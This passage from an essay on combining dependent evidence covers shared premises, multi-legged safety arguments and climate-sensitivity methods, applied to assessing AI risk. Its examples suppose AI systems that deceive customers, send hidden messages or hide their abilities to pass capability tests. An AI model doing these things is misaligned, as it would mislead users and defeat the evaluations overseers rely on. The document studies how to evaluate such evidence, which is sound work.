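Multiplying the three ratios would give the claim a probability of 51%, but the evidence supports 33%. The first line provides most of that support, and adding a thousand more lines that share the premise would raise the probability by less than one percentage point.

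The ceiling rises quickly as the premise becomes more certain. The results for three lines with the same values of a and b are below.

| Probability of K | Ceiling | Joint ratio for three lines | Probability of the claim, from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.97 | 33% |
| 80% | 5 | 4.71 | 54% |
| 90% | 10 | 8.77 | 69% |
| 99% | 100 | 39.3 | 91% |
| 100% | None | 64 | 94% |

Even a 1% doubt about the shared premise cuts the combined ratio for three lines of evidence from 64 to 39.

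### Testing the premise instead of adding lines

The last column of the first table shows that agreement makes K less likely. If K is true, the probability that all three lines appear is 0.2 × 0.8³ + 0.8 × 0.2³, or about 0.11. If K is false, it is 0.8³, or about 0.51. The agreement is nearly five times as probable if K is false, so the probability of K falls from 50% to about 18%. An artefact explains the agreement well because it would produce the lines whether or not the claim is true. If K is true, the lines agree only if an unlikely claim is true or three separate errors occurred.

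The effect is smaller when the claim is less surprising. Someone who started with an 80% probability for the claim would lower K only to about 45%, because she expected to see these lines of evidence anyway.

Suppose an assessor with three lines can run one more study. Using it to look for a fourth line of the same kind would not change her estimate much. The probability of the claim would rise from 33.0% to 33.2% if she found the line and fall to 32.0% if she didn't.

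She could instead run a check on K that gives a favourable result 90% of the time if K is true and 10% of the time if K is false. A favourable result would raise K to 66% and the claim to 69%. An unfavourable one would lower K to 2% and the claim to 22%, close to where it started. The favourable result has only about a 24% chance, but she would learn far more from either result than she could from a fourth line.

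One way to check a premise about an instrument is to calibrate the instrument. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann include two methods among the ways to get support from a doubtful instrument, which are calibrating it against more reliable ones and finding a theory that explains why it should work. A laboratory could run an automated grader on conversations that careful human readers have already classified. To check whether a model behaves at work as it does in tests, the laboratory could compare the model's test results with records of what it did at work.

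### What the ceiling depends on

The ceiling follows from the assumptions, and the assumption about the artefact matters most. Suppose that when K is false each line appears with some other probability, c, whether or not the claim is true. Then

joint ratio = (k × aⁿ + (1 − k) × cⁿ) / (k × bⁿ + (1 − k) × cⁿ)

With a = 0.8, b = 0.2 and k = 0.5 as before, the result depends heavily on c.

| Lines that appear | c = 0.5 | c = 0.8 | c = 1 |
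|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.86 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 3.07 | 1.88 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 4.79 | 1.97 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 111 | 2.00 | 1.11 |

When c is 0.5, each line is effectively a coin toss if the premise is false. Ten coin tosses rarely all land the same way, so ten agreeing lines are good evidence that K is true. With a 20% prior for the claim, the probability of K first falls from 50% to 39%, then rises to 96% after ten lines. The ceiling disappears because enough agreeing lines remove the doubt about the premise.

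When c is 1, a failed premise makes every line appear, and each line after the second weakens the case for the claim. If K and the claim were both true, about two lines in ten should fail to appear, so the appearance of all ten is better explained by a faulty method. An assessor therefore needs to ask how often an artefact would produce the evidence, as well as whether one is possible.

The ceiling also requires that the lines lose all their weight if K is false. Suppose instead that, even when K is false, each line would still appear with a probability of 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.6 if the claim is false. Three lines would then have a joint ratio of about 4.6, and further lines would keep adding weight. An experiment in an artificial setting might fit this case if behaviour in tests is a poor guide to ordinary use but still provides some evidence about it.

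If K is not independent of the claim, the k in the original formula becomes the probability that K is true when the claim is false. If that probability is only 30%, the ceiling falls from 2 to about 1.4, however likely K is when the claim is true.

The lines must also share one premise. If each of three lines had a separate premise with a 50% chance of being true, multiplying their ratios would correctly give 4.10. The ceiling also applies only to lines that need K. If K has a 50% chance of being true, a single line with a ratio of 4 that does not need K outweighs any number of lines that do.

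### Safety arguments with two legs

Engineers have worked on this problem for decades because regulators of dangerous systems often ask for more than one argument that a system is safe. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) mentions the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. The safety case for its reactor protection software had two "legs", which are separate arguments for the same claim, each with its own evidence and assumptions.

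Their paper shows why one leg is often insufficient. If a system handles 4,603 test demands without failing, an engineer can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, provided that the tests represent real use. Let α be the doubt that remains if this assumption is true, here 1%. Then

total doubt ≤ α × P(assumption true) + P(assumption false)

An engineer who is 99% sure of the assumption can have total doubt of almost 2%. More tests would reduce α but could not bring this bound below 1%. The bound is pessimistic because it is calculated as if the claim were false whenever the assumption is false. In the formula for a shared premise, the claim keeps its earlier probability if the premise is false. In both calculations, more evidence of the same kind cannot remove doubt about the premise it depends on.

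Bloomfield and Littlewood call two legs independent if their doubts multiply, so two legs that each give 90% confidence together give 99%. They expect real arguments to fall short of this. The rule also ignores the engineer's initial confidence, which matters here as much as it does for experts' estimates. If she starts at 80%, two conditionally independent legs that would each raise her confidence to 90% would together raise it to only about 95%.

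Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a model of one such argument. One leg tests the system, and the other uses mathematical verification to show that the program matches its specification. The model has six variables:

- the system's true probability of failing when someone calls on it, which the claim puts below 1 in 1,000
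- whether the specification correctly describes what the system should do
- whether verification succeeds
- whether the oracle, the method that decides if each test result was right, is correct
- whether the tests show any failures
- whether the assessor accepts the claim

The two legs depend on each other because whoever misunderstood the system's purpose when writing the specification may have made the same mistake in the oracle. The model also makes the pessimistic assumptions that any system passes verification against a wrong specification and that a wrong oracle never reports a failure, so c is 1 for both legs in the notation above.

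In the paper's most encouraging example, either leg alone leaves a doubt of about 12%, and both together leave 4.5%. Even here, the remaining doubt is about three times the 1.4% that multiplying the two doubts would give.

The example is also more favourable than it first appears. Littlewood and Wright describe its doubts about the specification and the oracle as positively associated, but the probabilities they give imply a negative association. The oracle has a 71% chance of being correct if the specification is wrong and 38% if it is right, so each leg tends to be sound where the other is weak. With a positive association of the same size, the paper's formula gives a doubt of about 9%.

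Another of their examples does have a positive association. The specification and the oracle each have an 80% chance of being correct, and both are wrong 10% of the time, compared with 4% if they were independent. Verification alone leaves a doubt of 12%, testing alone leaves 7.4%, and the two together leave 6.2%. Using both is still better than using either alone, but adding verification to testing helps only a little.

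### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright also found cases where a success makes the claim less likely. In one, an engineer starts out 99.6% confident that the system meets its target. After 17,921 tests without a failure, her confidence falls to 66.8%.

This happens because the engineer starts out believing that the typical failure rate of a system with a correct specification is about 1 in 2,500. That rate easily meets the target of 1 in 1,000, but it implies about seven failures in 17,921 tests. A clean record is therefore surprising even for a good system, while a faulty oracle would guarantee one, so the probability that the oracle is wrong rises from 0.6% to 47%. A wrong oracle makes a wrong specification more likely, and systems with wrong specifications tend to be worse, so the engineer also loses confidence in the system.

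The same could happen with evidence that an AI system is safe. If even a well-behaved model would occasionally give an answer that the scorer marks as harmful, a perfect score over thousands of trials is a reason to inspect the scorer.

In a stranger case, two lines of evidence would each raise confidence on their own. The table shows the probability that the system meets its target and the probability that its specification is wrong.

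| Evidence | System meets its target | Specification is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 0.03% |
| Successful verification | 96.6% | 3.9% |
| 10,006 tests without failure | 99.96% | 0.04% |
| Both | 96.7% | 3.7% |

Testing alone leaves the engineer almost certain. When verification also succeeds, her doubt rises from about 0.04% to 3.3%.

Littlewood and Wright trace this to the link between the specification and the oracle. A long run of clean tests makes it slightly more likely that the oracle is wrong, and therefore that the specification is wrong too, so verification can add less. The figures show a small effect, with testing raising the probability of a wrong specification from 0.03% to 0.04%.

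The successful verification does the most to weaken the combined evidence. In this example, a system with a correct specification has less than a 1% chance of passing, because the system is unlikely to be perfect and the verification almost never passes an imperfect one, whereas a system with a wrong specification always passes. Passing is therefore more than a hundred times more probable if the specification is wrong, which raises the probability of a wrong specification to 3.7%. In nearly all of those cases the oracle is also wrong, so the clean test record loses its value as evidence too.

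In the opposite order, adding tests to verification hardly ever seems to lower confidence. Littlewood and Wright searched for a case where it does so even though both legs are supportive, and found none. They found one case where the tests add almost nothing. Verification alone raises confidence from 59% to 67.02%, the tests alone would raise it to 71%, and both together raise it to 67.03%.

They also proved that adding tests without failures can never lower confidence in a stricter claim, that the system never fails. A perfect system is certain to pass every test, and no fault in the oracle can make a clean record more probable than that. Favorable results can lower confidence in a claim only if they are more probable when the claim is false than when it is true.

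These cases come from a deliberately simple model. Littlewood and Wright searched for them by computer and concede some of the starting beliefs look unrealistic, such as near certainty that the specification is correct. They leave open whether real experts would hold beliefs that produce such reversals. Their pessimistic assumptions also make the reversals stronger, because a real verification would sometimes fail when the specification is wrong.

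### Does varied evidence always count for more?

Many philosophers of science accept the variety-of-evidence thesis. Claveau and Grenier's *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* states it as the claim that more diverse evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. The thesis fails in several formal models, even though it sounds obvious.

Bovens and Hartmann compare two positive reports from one instrument with one report from each of two independent instruments. An instrument is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, which gives a positive report with a fixed probability whatever the facts are. Let k be the probability that an instrument is reliable and c the probability that a randomiser gives a positive report. One instrument gives stronger support than two when

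(1 − k) × (1 − c) > 1/2

Suppose an instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable and is otherwise a randomiser that gives a positive report 10% of the time. If the fact being tested has a prior probability of 10%, two positive reports from separate instruments raise it to 58%, while two from the same instrument raise it to 74%. A randomiser would rarely give two positive reports in a row, so the agreement raises the probability that the single instrument is reliable from 20% to 71%. With separate instruments, one could be a randomiser that happened to give a positive report, so the probability that each is reliable rises only to 41%.

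Multiple reports from a single source can therefore support a claim when they agree, because their agreement raises trust in the source. This is a more extreme version of the c = 0.5 case in the earlier table, and it requires the source's errors to differ from one report to the next.

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected to that assumption because an unreliable source may be systematically biased and give the same wrong answer every time. If so, a second report from the same source is no evidence that the source is reliable. When Claveau compared fully shared with fully independent sources on this basis, the variety-of-evidence thesis held again.

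Claveau and Grenier kept the biased sources but also allowed each report to concern a different consequence of the hypothesis. In one of their examples, the hypothesis starts with a probability of 50%, and the source has a 75% chance of being reliable. Each consequence holds 33% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1% of the time if it is false. A positive report about one consequence raises the hypothesis's probability to 79%. A second positive report from the same source about the same consequence leaves it at 79%, because the source was certain to repeat itself. If the second positive report is about a different consequence, the probability falls to 67%.

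The more varied evidence does worse here because it reduces trust in the source. Even if the hypothesis is true, both consequences hold only about 11% of the time. A bias towards positive reports would explain the two reports just as well, and the probability of such a bias rises from 8% to 39% after the first report and 67% after the second. Bovens and Hartmann found a similar effect in their model, where a second positive report about a different consequence can lower confidence if the instrument was doubtful from the start and a randomiser would often give positive reports.

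In Claveau and Grenier's model, two fully independent sources always support a hypothesis more strongly than one shared source does. But checking a different consequence of the hypothesis can add less support than checking the same one again. In another example with two independent sources, two reports about the same consequence raise the hypothesis's probability from 50% to 85%, while reports about two different consequences raise it to 79%. The first report makes its own consequence fairly likely, so a second source can confirm that consequence more easily than one that is still improbable.

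Claveau and Grenier also varied the degree of independence between the consequences. In about 28% of the combinations of values they tried, a slight increase in variety did not strengthen the support. Nobody knows how often each combination occurs in practice, so this figure is not the probability that the thesis fails. They still recommend variety as a rule of thumb.

Their model and Bovens and Hartmann's both treat an unreliable source as worthless, which *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) criticises as unrealistic. The formula for a shared premise likewise treats the lines as worthless when K is false. Real instruments are usually between perfect and useless, so none of these models can give the exact value of varied evidence.

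Biased sources are probably the better model for most tests of AI systems, since a badly worded prompt or a faulty grader tends to cause the same error each time. Repeated agreement from one test should therefore not raise trust in it much.

### Scepticism about convergence

Some philosophers doubt that agreement between different methods has any special value. In *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, Hudson (2026) rejects the idea that a claim becomes more credible because several procedures lead to it. He gives three main reasons.

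First, Hudson thinks conditional independence is too easy to achieve. If a scientist repeats an experiment a day later, the new run differs slightly from the old one. Hudson argues that, given that the claim is true, the first result does not affect the chance of the second. The scientist could then pile up support for the claim by making trivial changes to one experiment, which is absurd, and the diversity of the evidence would not matter.

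Second, different procedures can lead to the same false conclusion. Hudson imagines three people in the sixteenth century who believe, for different reasons, that the sun goes round the earth. One trusts the Church, one has read Copernicus and found his arguments weak, and one has read Ptolemy and found him convincing.

The third objection concerns an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, in which several witnesses report the same licence number on a taxi. Salmon takes the reports to be correct because the witnesses would be very unlikely to agree by chance. But Hudson points out that the driver might have fitted a trick plate. All the witnesses would then report the same false number because they have similar eyesight and read letters and digits in the same way.

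The best reply to the first objection is that conditional independence must also hold when the claim is false. Hudson includes this condition when he discusses Salmon, but his argument about trivial changes considers only the case where the claim is true. If a thermometer always reads two degrees too high and shows a fever in a healthy patient, it will almost certainly do so again a minute later, so the second reading adds very little evidence.

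Including the shared premise in the calculation also shows why diverse experiments matter. Trivial variations on one experiment all share the premise that the method works. If that premise has a 50% chance of being true and the other values are those in the first table, the variations' joint ratio cannot exceed 2, however many there are. Three experiments that each depend on a different premise have a joint ratio of 4.10, and more such experiments would keep raising it.

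Hudson considers a proposal of this kind, by the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, to hold common causes fixed as well as the truth of the claim. He objects that many common causes are irrelevant, such as two reports both being in blue ink, and that once we allow for common causes we can no longer assume that each procedure is right more often than not. The first objection is easy to answer, because an assessor needs to model only the common causes that could make two reports agree on a false claim, and blue ink could not. The second is fair, and is a reason to estimate k rather than assume it is high.

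The trick plate is a shared premise of this type. A plate with six letters or digits has about 2.2 billion possible numbers, so ten witnesses who agree cannot all be guessing. Their agreement doesn't rule out a trick plate, but trick plates are rare. If one taxi in 10,000 had one, the ceiling on the weight of the witnesses' evidence would still be about 10,000 or more. The sixteenth-century believers had a weaker case, because they all relied on seeing the sun appear to cross the sky and couldn't independently check whether that appearance was misleading. Convergence can raise the probability of a claim even though people can agree on a falsehood.

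Hudson prefers what he calls coherence arguments, which use different procedures to discover different properties of a thing. For example, someone who finds that an object tastes sweet, is white inside and is crunchy can conclude that it is an apple. He thinks such an argument would have exposed the error about the sun, because Galileo's telescope showed that Venus has phases, which are hard to explain if everything circles the earth, and that Jupiter has moons.

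This is good advice about where to look for evidence, but it does not avoid the problem of shared premises. Each property of the apple is a separate piece of evidence for the same claim, so an assessor still has to ask what could have produced all of them if the claim were false. Galileo's two discoveries also depended on the same telescope, so anyone who distrusted it had reason to doubt both.

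## Handling dependence that cannot be measured

To use the formula for a shared premise, an assessor needs the probability that the premise is true and the probability that the lines of evidence would agree if it were false. For most premises about AI, nobody has measured either. Climate scientists faced a similar problem when they combined several lines of evidence about global warming, and their published assessment explains in unusual detail how they handled it.

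### Three lines of evidence about climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth eventually warms when carbon dioxide in the air doubles. A 1979 report put it between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave the same range in 2013. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) narrowed that range with three lines of evidence: physical processes such as the response of clouds to warming, the record of warming since industrialisation, and the climates of the distant past.

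For each line of evidence, the researchers calculated the probability of the evidence at each possible value of climate sensitivity, then combined the results using Bayes' rule. Where two estimates relied on the same uncertain quantity, they entered it as a single variable. For example, the estimates from a cold period about 20,000 years ago and a warm period about 3 million years ago both use the extra heat that a doubling of carbon dioxide traps. The calculation therefore allows for both estimates shifting if the true figure is higher than expected. This link had very little effect because the shared quantity contributed only a small part of the total uncertainty.

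Sherwood and colleagues also looked for links between the three main lines of evidence. An unknown factor makes the combined estimate less certain than it seems if it pushes two lines in the same direction, and more certain if it pushes them in opposite directions. Suppose two estimates each have a standard error of 1°C. Their average has a standard error of 0.71°C if the errors are independent, 0.87°C if they have a correlation of 0.5, and 0.5°C if the correlation is −0.5. To be cautious, Sherwood and colleagues ignored links that seemed to make the estimate more certain and concentrated on those that would make it less certain.

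They suspected that any dependence came mainly from the climate models, which they had used in all three lines of evidence. They argue that each line relies on different parts of the models. For instance, the process evidence uses how clouds respond to the global average temperature, while the historical evidence uses regional differences in warming. These two features appear to be uncorrelated across collections of climate models.

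Another possible link was that modellers already knew how much the Earth had warmed in the twentieth century. If they adjusted or discarded models that did not reproduce this warming, the process evidence would partly repeat the historical evidence. Sherwood and colleagues therefore checked the process estimates against observations unrelated to historical warming. They also avoided estimates of air pollution's cooling effect that other scientists had derived from the temperature record. A third link was harder to remove, because estimating climate sensitivity from either historical or ancient warming requires climate models.

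Sherwood and colleagues left out one source of evidence, a sudden warming about 56 million years ago. Scientists estimate its temperature and carbon dioxide levels from chemical traces much like those they use for the later warm period, so the two sets of estimates probably share errors. In a trial calculation that assumed an 80% correlation between these errors, adding the older event slightly lowered the combined estimate and made very high values a little less likely. But the calculation also needed a largely arbitrary allowance for how different the Earth was at the time, and Sherwood and colleagues decided not to rely on it.

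The final 66% range for climate sensitivity was 2.6°C to 3.9°C. With different starting assumptions and allowances for uncertainties that are hard to quantify, this range stayed within 2.3°C to 4.5°C. The 5–95% range was 2.3°C to 4.7°C, and its limits reached 2.0°C and 5.7°C in the same tests. The upper limits moved at least twice as far as the lower ones, so the case against a low sensitivity is more robust than the case against a high one.

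The assessment also describes what would have to be true for the sensitivity to be extreme. The cold-period evidence fits a value of 1°C only if the ice age was just 3°C colder than recent pre-industrial times, the smallest difference in the available estimates, and the ice sheets had two to four times their usual estimated effect on the planet's heat balance. Readers can judge how likely this combination is even if they distrust the final probabilities.

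Much of this has no counterpart in AI risk. Climate sensitivity describes a hypothetical experiment, but a physical equation connects it to temperatures and gas concentrations that scientists can estimate from measurements. No equation connects the result of a deception test to the probability that people will lose control of AI. Climate scientists also have records of several past climate changes with different causes, whereas nobody has records of earlier civilisations that built advanced AI. Climate scientists could use collections of models to check whether two errors tend to occur together, but an assessor of AI risk usually has to guess. Assessors can still copy the procedure, including the decision to leave out a line of evidence that mostly repeats another.

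### The same evidence under different methods

Suppose three laboratories use the same automated grader to test AI systems for deception. If the grader is sound, their results have likelihood ratios of 2, 4 and 8 for the claim that such systems will deceive customers. Customers' complaints, which do not depend on the grader, have a likelihood ratio of 3. The claim's prior probability is 10%.

| How the assessor treats the three tests | Joint ratio of the tests | Probability of the claim with the complaints added |
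|---|---|---|
| Multiplies all three ratios | 64 | 96% |
| Models the grader as a shared premise with an 80% chance of being sound | 4.7 | 61% |
| Groups the tests under one trait that has a ratio of 5 | 4.6 | 61% |
| Counts only the strongest test | 8 | 73% |
| Counts only the weakest test | 2 | 40% |
| Averages the tests | 4 | 57% |

The calculation with a shared premise assumes that an unsound grader would produce each result as often as a true claim would. Such a calculation is usually the best method when the assessor can name the common cause, because it also identifies what to check next. However, she must judge how likely the grader is to be sound and what results to expect if it is not, and she may overlook other common causes.

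Grouping places an intermediate trait between the evidence and the claim. In this case the trait is a tendency to deceive in tests, with a 75% probability if the claim is true and 15% if it is false. Since the tests can at most establish the trait, their joint ratio cannot exceed the trait's ratio of 5. Grouping protects less against overcounting when the trait is strong evidence for the claim. If the trait had a ratio of 50, the same three tests would have a joint ratio of about 25, even though all three results might come from one faulty grader.

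The Digital Consciousness Model uses grouping on a large scale. Shiller and colleagues connect its 206 indicators to 20 general features, such as intelligence and self-modelling, through 70 narrower ones. They run a separate calculation for each of 13 views about what consciousness depends on, then average the results, weighting each by how plausible a small group of experts found the view. Averaging matters because the 13 calculations draw on the same pool of indicators, so multiplying the results as if they were independent could count one indicator many times.

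Shiller and colleagues urge caution about the model's probabilities, but they are more willing to compare systems. They found that the evidence weighed against 2024 language models being conscious, but much less strongly than it did against ELIZA, a simple early chatbot. Mistakes about dependence may distort such comparisons less than they distort the probabilities, because the same mistakes affect both systems.

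Counting each group once is simpler, but the result depends on which item the assessor keeps, and it discards information when the items are only partly dependent. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much accuracy this loses in an artificial case where two independent sources each produce three yes-or-no reports, and each report has a 65% chance of being right. The next table shows how far the final probability under each of three rules typically is from the correct one, in percentage points (the square root of the average squared error).

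| Correlation between reports from one source | Probability after three agreeing reports from one source, starting from 50% | Error if every report counts | Error if only each source's first report counts | Error if each source gets one vote, by majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 0 | 21 | 14 |
| 0.3 | 74% | 10 | 15 | 7 |
| 0.6 | 69% | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| 1 | 65% | 17 | 0 | 0 |

Counting only each source's first report does worse than counting every report when the correlation is 0.3 or lower. Giving each source one vote, decided by the majority of its three reports, does better than counting every report when the correlation is 0.3 or higher. Both rules give three agreeing reports the weight of one. The majority rule does better than the first-report rule at every correlation below 1, because it doesn't rely on a first report that the source's other two contradict. An assessor who wants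 to count each laboratory once should therefore look at all of its results before choosing its single entry.

Averaging within a group and multiplying between groups uses every item. Subjective logic, a system for calculating with uncertain opinions, makes a similar distinction. It divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, use cumulative fusion for independent evidence and averaging fusion for dependent evidence. With r pieces of evidence for the claim and s against it, and the usual setting for a yes-or-no question,

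belief = r / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Suppose two sources each have eight pieces of evidence for a claim and none against, so each has a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. Cumulative fusion adds their evidence, which raises belief to 16/18, or about 0.89, and lowers uncertainty to about 0.11. Averaging fusion leaves both figures unchanged, which is correct if both sources have the same eight pieces.

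Averaging lets weak support reduce the effect of strong support. If the second source has only two pieces of evidence, the average is five and belief falls to 0.71, even though both sources favour the claim. In the deception example, adding a fourth test with a ratio of 1 would lower the average from 4 to about 2.8. A developer could therefore weaken an alarming group of results by adding uninformative tests.

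Herd and colleagues call opinions independent if the evidence behind them does not overlap, and note that this differs from statistical independence. Under their definition, two laboratories with separate data might count as independent even if they used the same faulty grader.

### The strongest line is not a guaranteed minimum

Engineers often combine sensor readings without knowing how their errors are related. One conservative method, covariance intersection, combines two estimates of a quantity with variances v1 and v2 by choosing a weight w between 0 and 1:

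1 / combined variance = w / v1 + (1 − w) / v2

For a single quantity, the stated precision of the combined estimate is never higher than that of the more precise of the two, and combining an estimate with itself changes nothing. Shao and colleagues mention a similar "cautious rule" for combining beliefs that may rest on overlapping evidence. Both methods give up some information to guard against double-counting.

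For a claim that is either true or false, two agreeing lines of evidence can have less weight together than either has alone. An assessor therefore can't safely report the strongest single line as a minimum and treat everything else as a bonus, although these methods may suggest it. Suppose that deceptive AI systems usually either send hidden messages or falsify reports, but rarely do both, while a faulty grader that wrongly finds one of these signs in an honest system usually finds the other too. Each sign is twice as likely to appear if the system is deceptive (50%) as if it is honest (25%), but both together are half as likely (10% compared with 20%).

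Each sign alone has a likelihood ratio of 2, but the two together have a ratio of 0.5. From even odds, either sign alone would raise the probability of deception to 67%, but both would lower it to 33%. Littlewood and Wright found the same kind of reversal in safety arguments.

The strongest line is a minimum only if the other lines would still favour the claim, or at least not count against it, once the assessor had taken the strongest into account. A true minimum for two lines is

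joint ratio ≥ (a1 + a2 − 1) / (the smaller of b1 and b2)

where a1 and a2 are the probabilities of the lines if the claim is true, and b1 and b2 are their probabilities if it is false. If the top is negative, the minimum is zero. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.2 for both lines, each has a ratio of 4 alone, but the guaranteed joint ratio is only 3. With a third such line it falls to 2. Someone who refuses to assume anything about dependence can therefore guarantee less as more evidence agrees. To get a useful answer, the assessor has to give reasons for ruling out some kinds of dependence.

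### Repeating the calculation

The assessor can try several values for the dependence if she cannot settle on one. These are the results for the deception example at different probabilities that the grader is sound.

| Probability that the grader is sound | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40% |
| 80% | 61% |
| 90% | 75% |
| 99% | 93% |
| 100% | 96% |

Working out where the conclusion changes is often more useful. The claim is more likely than not if the grader has at least a 68% chance of being sound. Two people who estimate that chance differently can still agree on this conclusion if both their estimates are above 68%. But if a decision required 90% confidence in the claim, the grader would have to be about 98% likely to be sound.

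Sherwood and colleagues also recommend considering what happens if someone dismisses a whole line of evidence. The complaints alone would raise the claim's probability from 10% to 25%, and the three tests alone would raise it to 34% if the grader had an 80% chance of being sound.

This method gives no single answer, and a wide enough range can make any conclusion look uncertain. A range also covers only the assumptions the assessor chose to vary. In this example, she varied the chance of a faulty grader but always assumed that a faulty grader would affect all three tests in the same way. She should choose the ranges before she sees how they affect the answer, and explain why values outside them are implausible.

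### Objections that depend on one another

Developers face a version of this problem when they make a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examine part of a case that an AI system cannot help with serious cyberattacks. That part has seven components, and they needed 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% confidence in the whole part. They caution that this result assumes the components are independent and must all be true, and that a case with several diverse arguments for the same claim might do better.

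Overall confidence can be calculated by multiplying the confidence in each component or by adding up the doubts. With a doubt of 0.7% about each component, the two methods give nearly the same answer, but they differ more when the doubts are larger. Adding has an advantage when objections may depend on one another, because the probability that at least one objection is correct cannot be greater than the sum of their separate probabilities, however they depend on one another.

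Suppose each of seven components is open to an objection that has a 5% chance of being correct. The doubts add up to 35%, so confidence in the whole is at least 65%, however the objections are related. If the objections are independent, multiplying gives about 70%. If they are either all correct or all mistaken, confidence is 95%. Dependence raises confidence here because all seven components have to be true, but it lowers confidence when a developer needs only one of several arguments to succeed.

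An assessor can also count the same doubt twice. If two components both rely on an assumption with an 80% chance of being true, and each has a 90% chance of being true if the assumption holds, the probability that both are true is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 65%. Someone who lowered each component to 72% to account for the assumption and then multiplied them would get 52%. Herd and colleagues prevent this by marking an assumption as used once it has entered the calculation, so that nobody applies it again further up the argument.

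Barrett and colleagues suggest prioritizing objections by how much each one threatens the argument, how likely it is to be correct, and how much work it would take to resolve. Objections with a common cause deserve high priority. For example, the possibility that a model is hiding its abilities could undermine every test in the case that found it incapable, and one investigation could answer several objections.

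They also propose having language models act as the experts who estimate the probabilities in a safety case, which would make the estimates easier to reproduce. But reproducible estimates can still share an error. Shao and colleagues cite research showing that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors, even when different companies built them. The effective number of sources in a panel of ten models may therefore be far below ten.

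### Is a single probability necessary?

Some analysts think a single probability is a poor way to express this much ignorance. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, argues this using the example of a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank, and three sides that nobody has seen. If the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. But the evidence only establishes that one of the six sides has a star, which gives a "Belief" of 1/6. Only two sides are known to be blank, so the "Plausibility" of a star is 4/6.

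Lohn recommends dividing an expert's opinion about a catastrophe into certainty that it will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. An estimate of 25% could come from someone who assigns these 25%, 75% and 0%, or from someone who assigns them 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6%. The first person has a great deal of evidence against a catastrophe, while the second has almost no evidence either way. Lohn thinks policymakers should know which position an expert holds, and suggests that they also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

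This is an advantage when lines of evidence share a doubtful premise, because the assessor can record her doubt about the premise as ignorance instead of treating it as evidence against the claim. But the method does not remove the dependence. In Lohn's courtroom example, one witness is 80% reliable and another is 75% reliable. If both accused the same man and their reliability were independent, the Belief in his guilt would be 1 − 0.2 × 0.25, or 95%. If the second witness had only repeated what the first told her, the Belief would still be 80%.

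There are also good reasons to state a probability. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million. For someone who cares only about the expected cost, it is worth buying if the probability of the loss is above 1%. A Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7% don't settle whether it is, but the buyer still has to decide, and turning the precaution down amounts to treating the probability as less than 1%. Probabilities also let others check a forecaster's record later. Barrett and colleagues add that numbers can help a developer see which doubts matter most and when it has done enough safety work, though they found credible numbers hard to obtain.

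An assessor can meet most of Lohn's concerns by giving a probability, its range under different assumptions, and the evidence that would change it. His two experts might both say 25% today, but the second should usually revise her estimate much more after a good new study.

### Whether language models discount repeated evidence

Analysts now often ask language models to summarise evidence, so a model's tendencies can affect the result before an assessor starts calculating. Metales and colleagues tested what makes older models accept repeated reports. Llama 3.2 accepted 71% of false statements when three identical reports came from three outlets, but none when they all came from one. For phi4, the share fell from 90% to 62%. Rewording also mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every false statement after three differently worded reports, and still accepted 36% when told that all three were rewrites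 of one story. The models were responding partly to differences in outlet and wording, which copies of a single story can easily have.

A model can also identify that two papers share a source but fail to account for this when weighing them as evidence. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave models a medical claim with a report of one clinical trial, then added either another paper on the same trial or a paper on a separate one. For one claim, that the drug erenumab reduces migraines, GPT-5.5 correctly identified which paper came from an independent trial in all ten attempts. When asked in a separate conversation to weigh the evidence, it counted the second paper on the same trial as independent confirmation in all five attempts.

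GPT-5.5 did the same in all three original cases that tested this. In two later cases, an instruction to group the evidence by trial reduced the error from four attempts in five to none, and the model still counted the independent trial. Other models gave mixed results. Five cases are too few to estimate how often the problem occurs, and repeating a question shows only how stable a model's answer is.

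In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) found a similar gap between how models judge evidence and how they use it. In one set of logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a proposed answer still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when it was presented as outside evidence. Models were also more easily persuaded by wrong answers that they were already inclined to give. If one language model writes a summary and a similar model checks it, the second model may therefore be especially likely to accept the first model's mistakes.

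General advice to be careful may not be enough. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that asking one family of models to consider source credibility and the effect of repetition weakened their bias towards repeated claims, but did not make them consistently prefer the sources they had originally trusted more.

More specific instructions can also do harm, as Shao and colleagues found when they gave four recent models the artificial reports described above, along with how reliable the reports were and how strongly they were correlated. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the correct probabilities. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to agreeing reports from one source, and GPT-6 Luna's answers tended to stay close to the starting probability.

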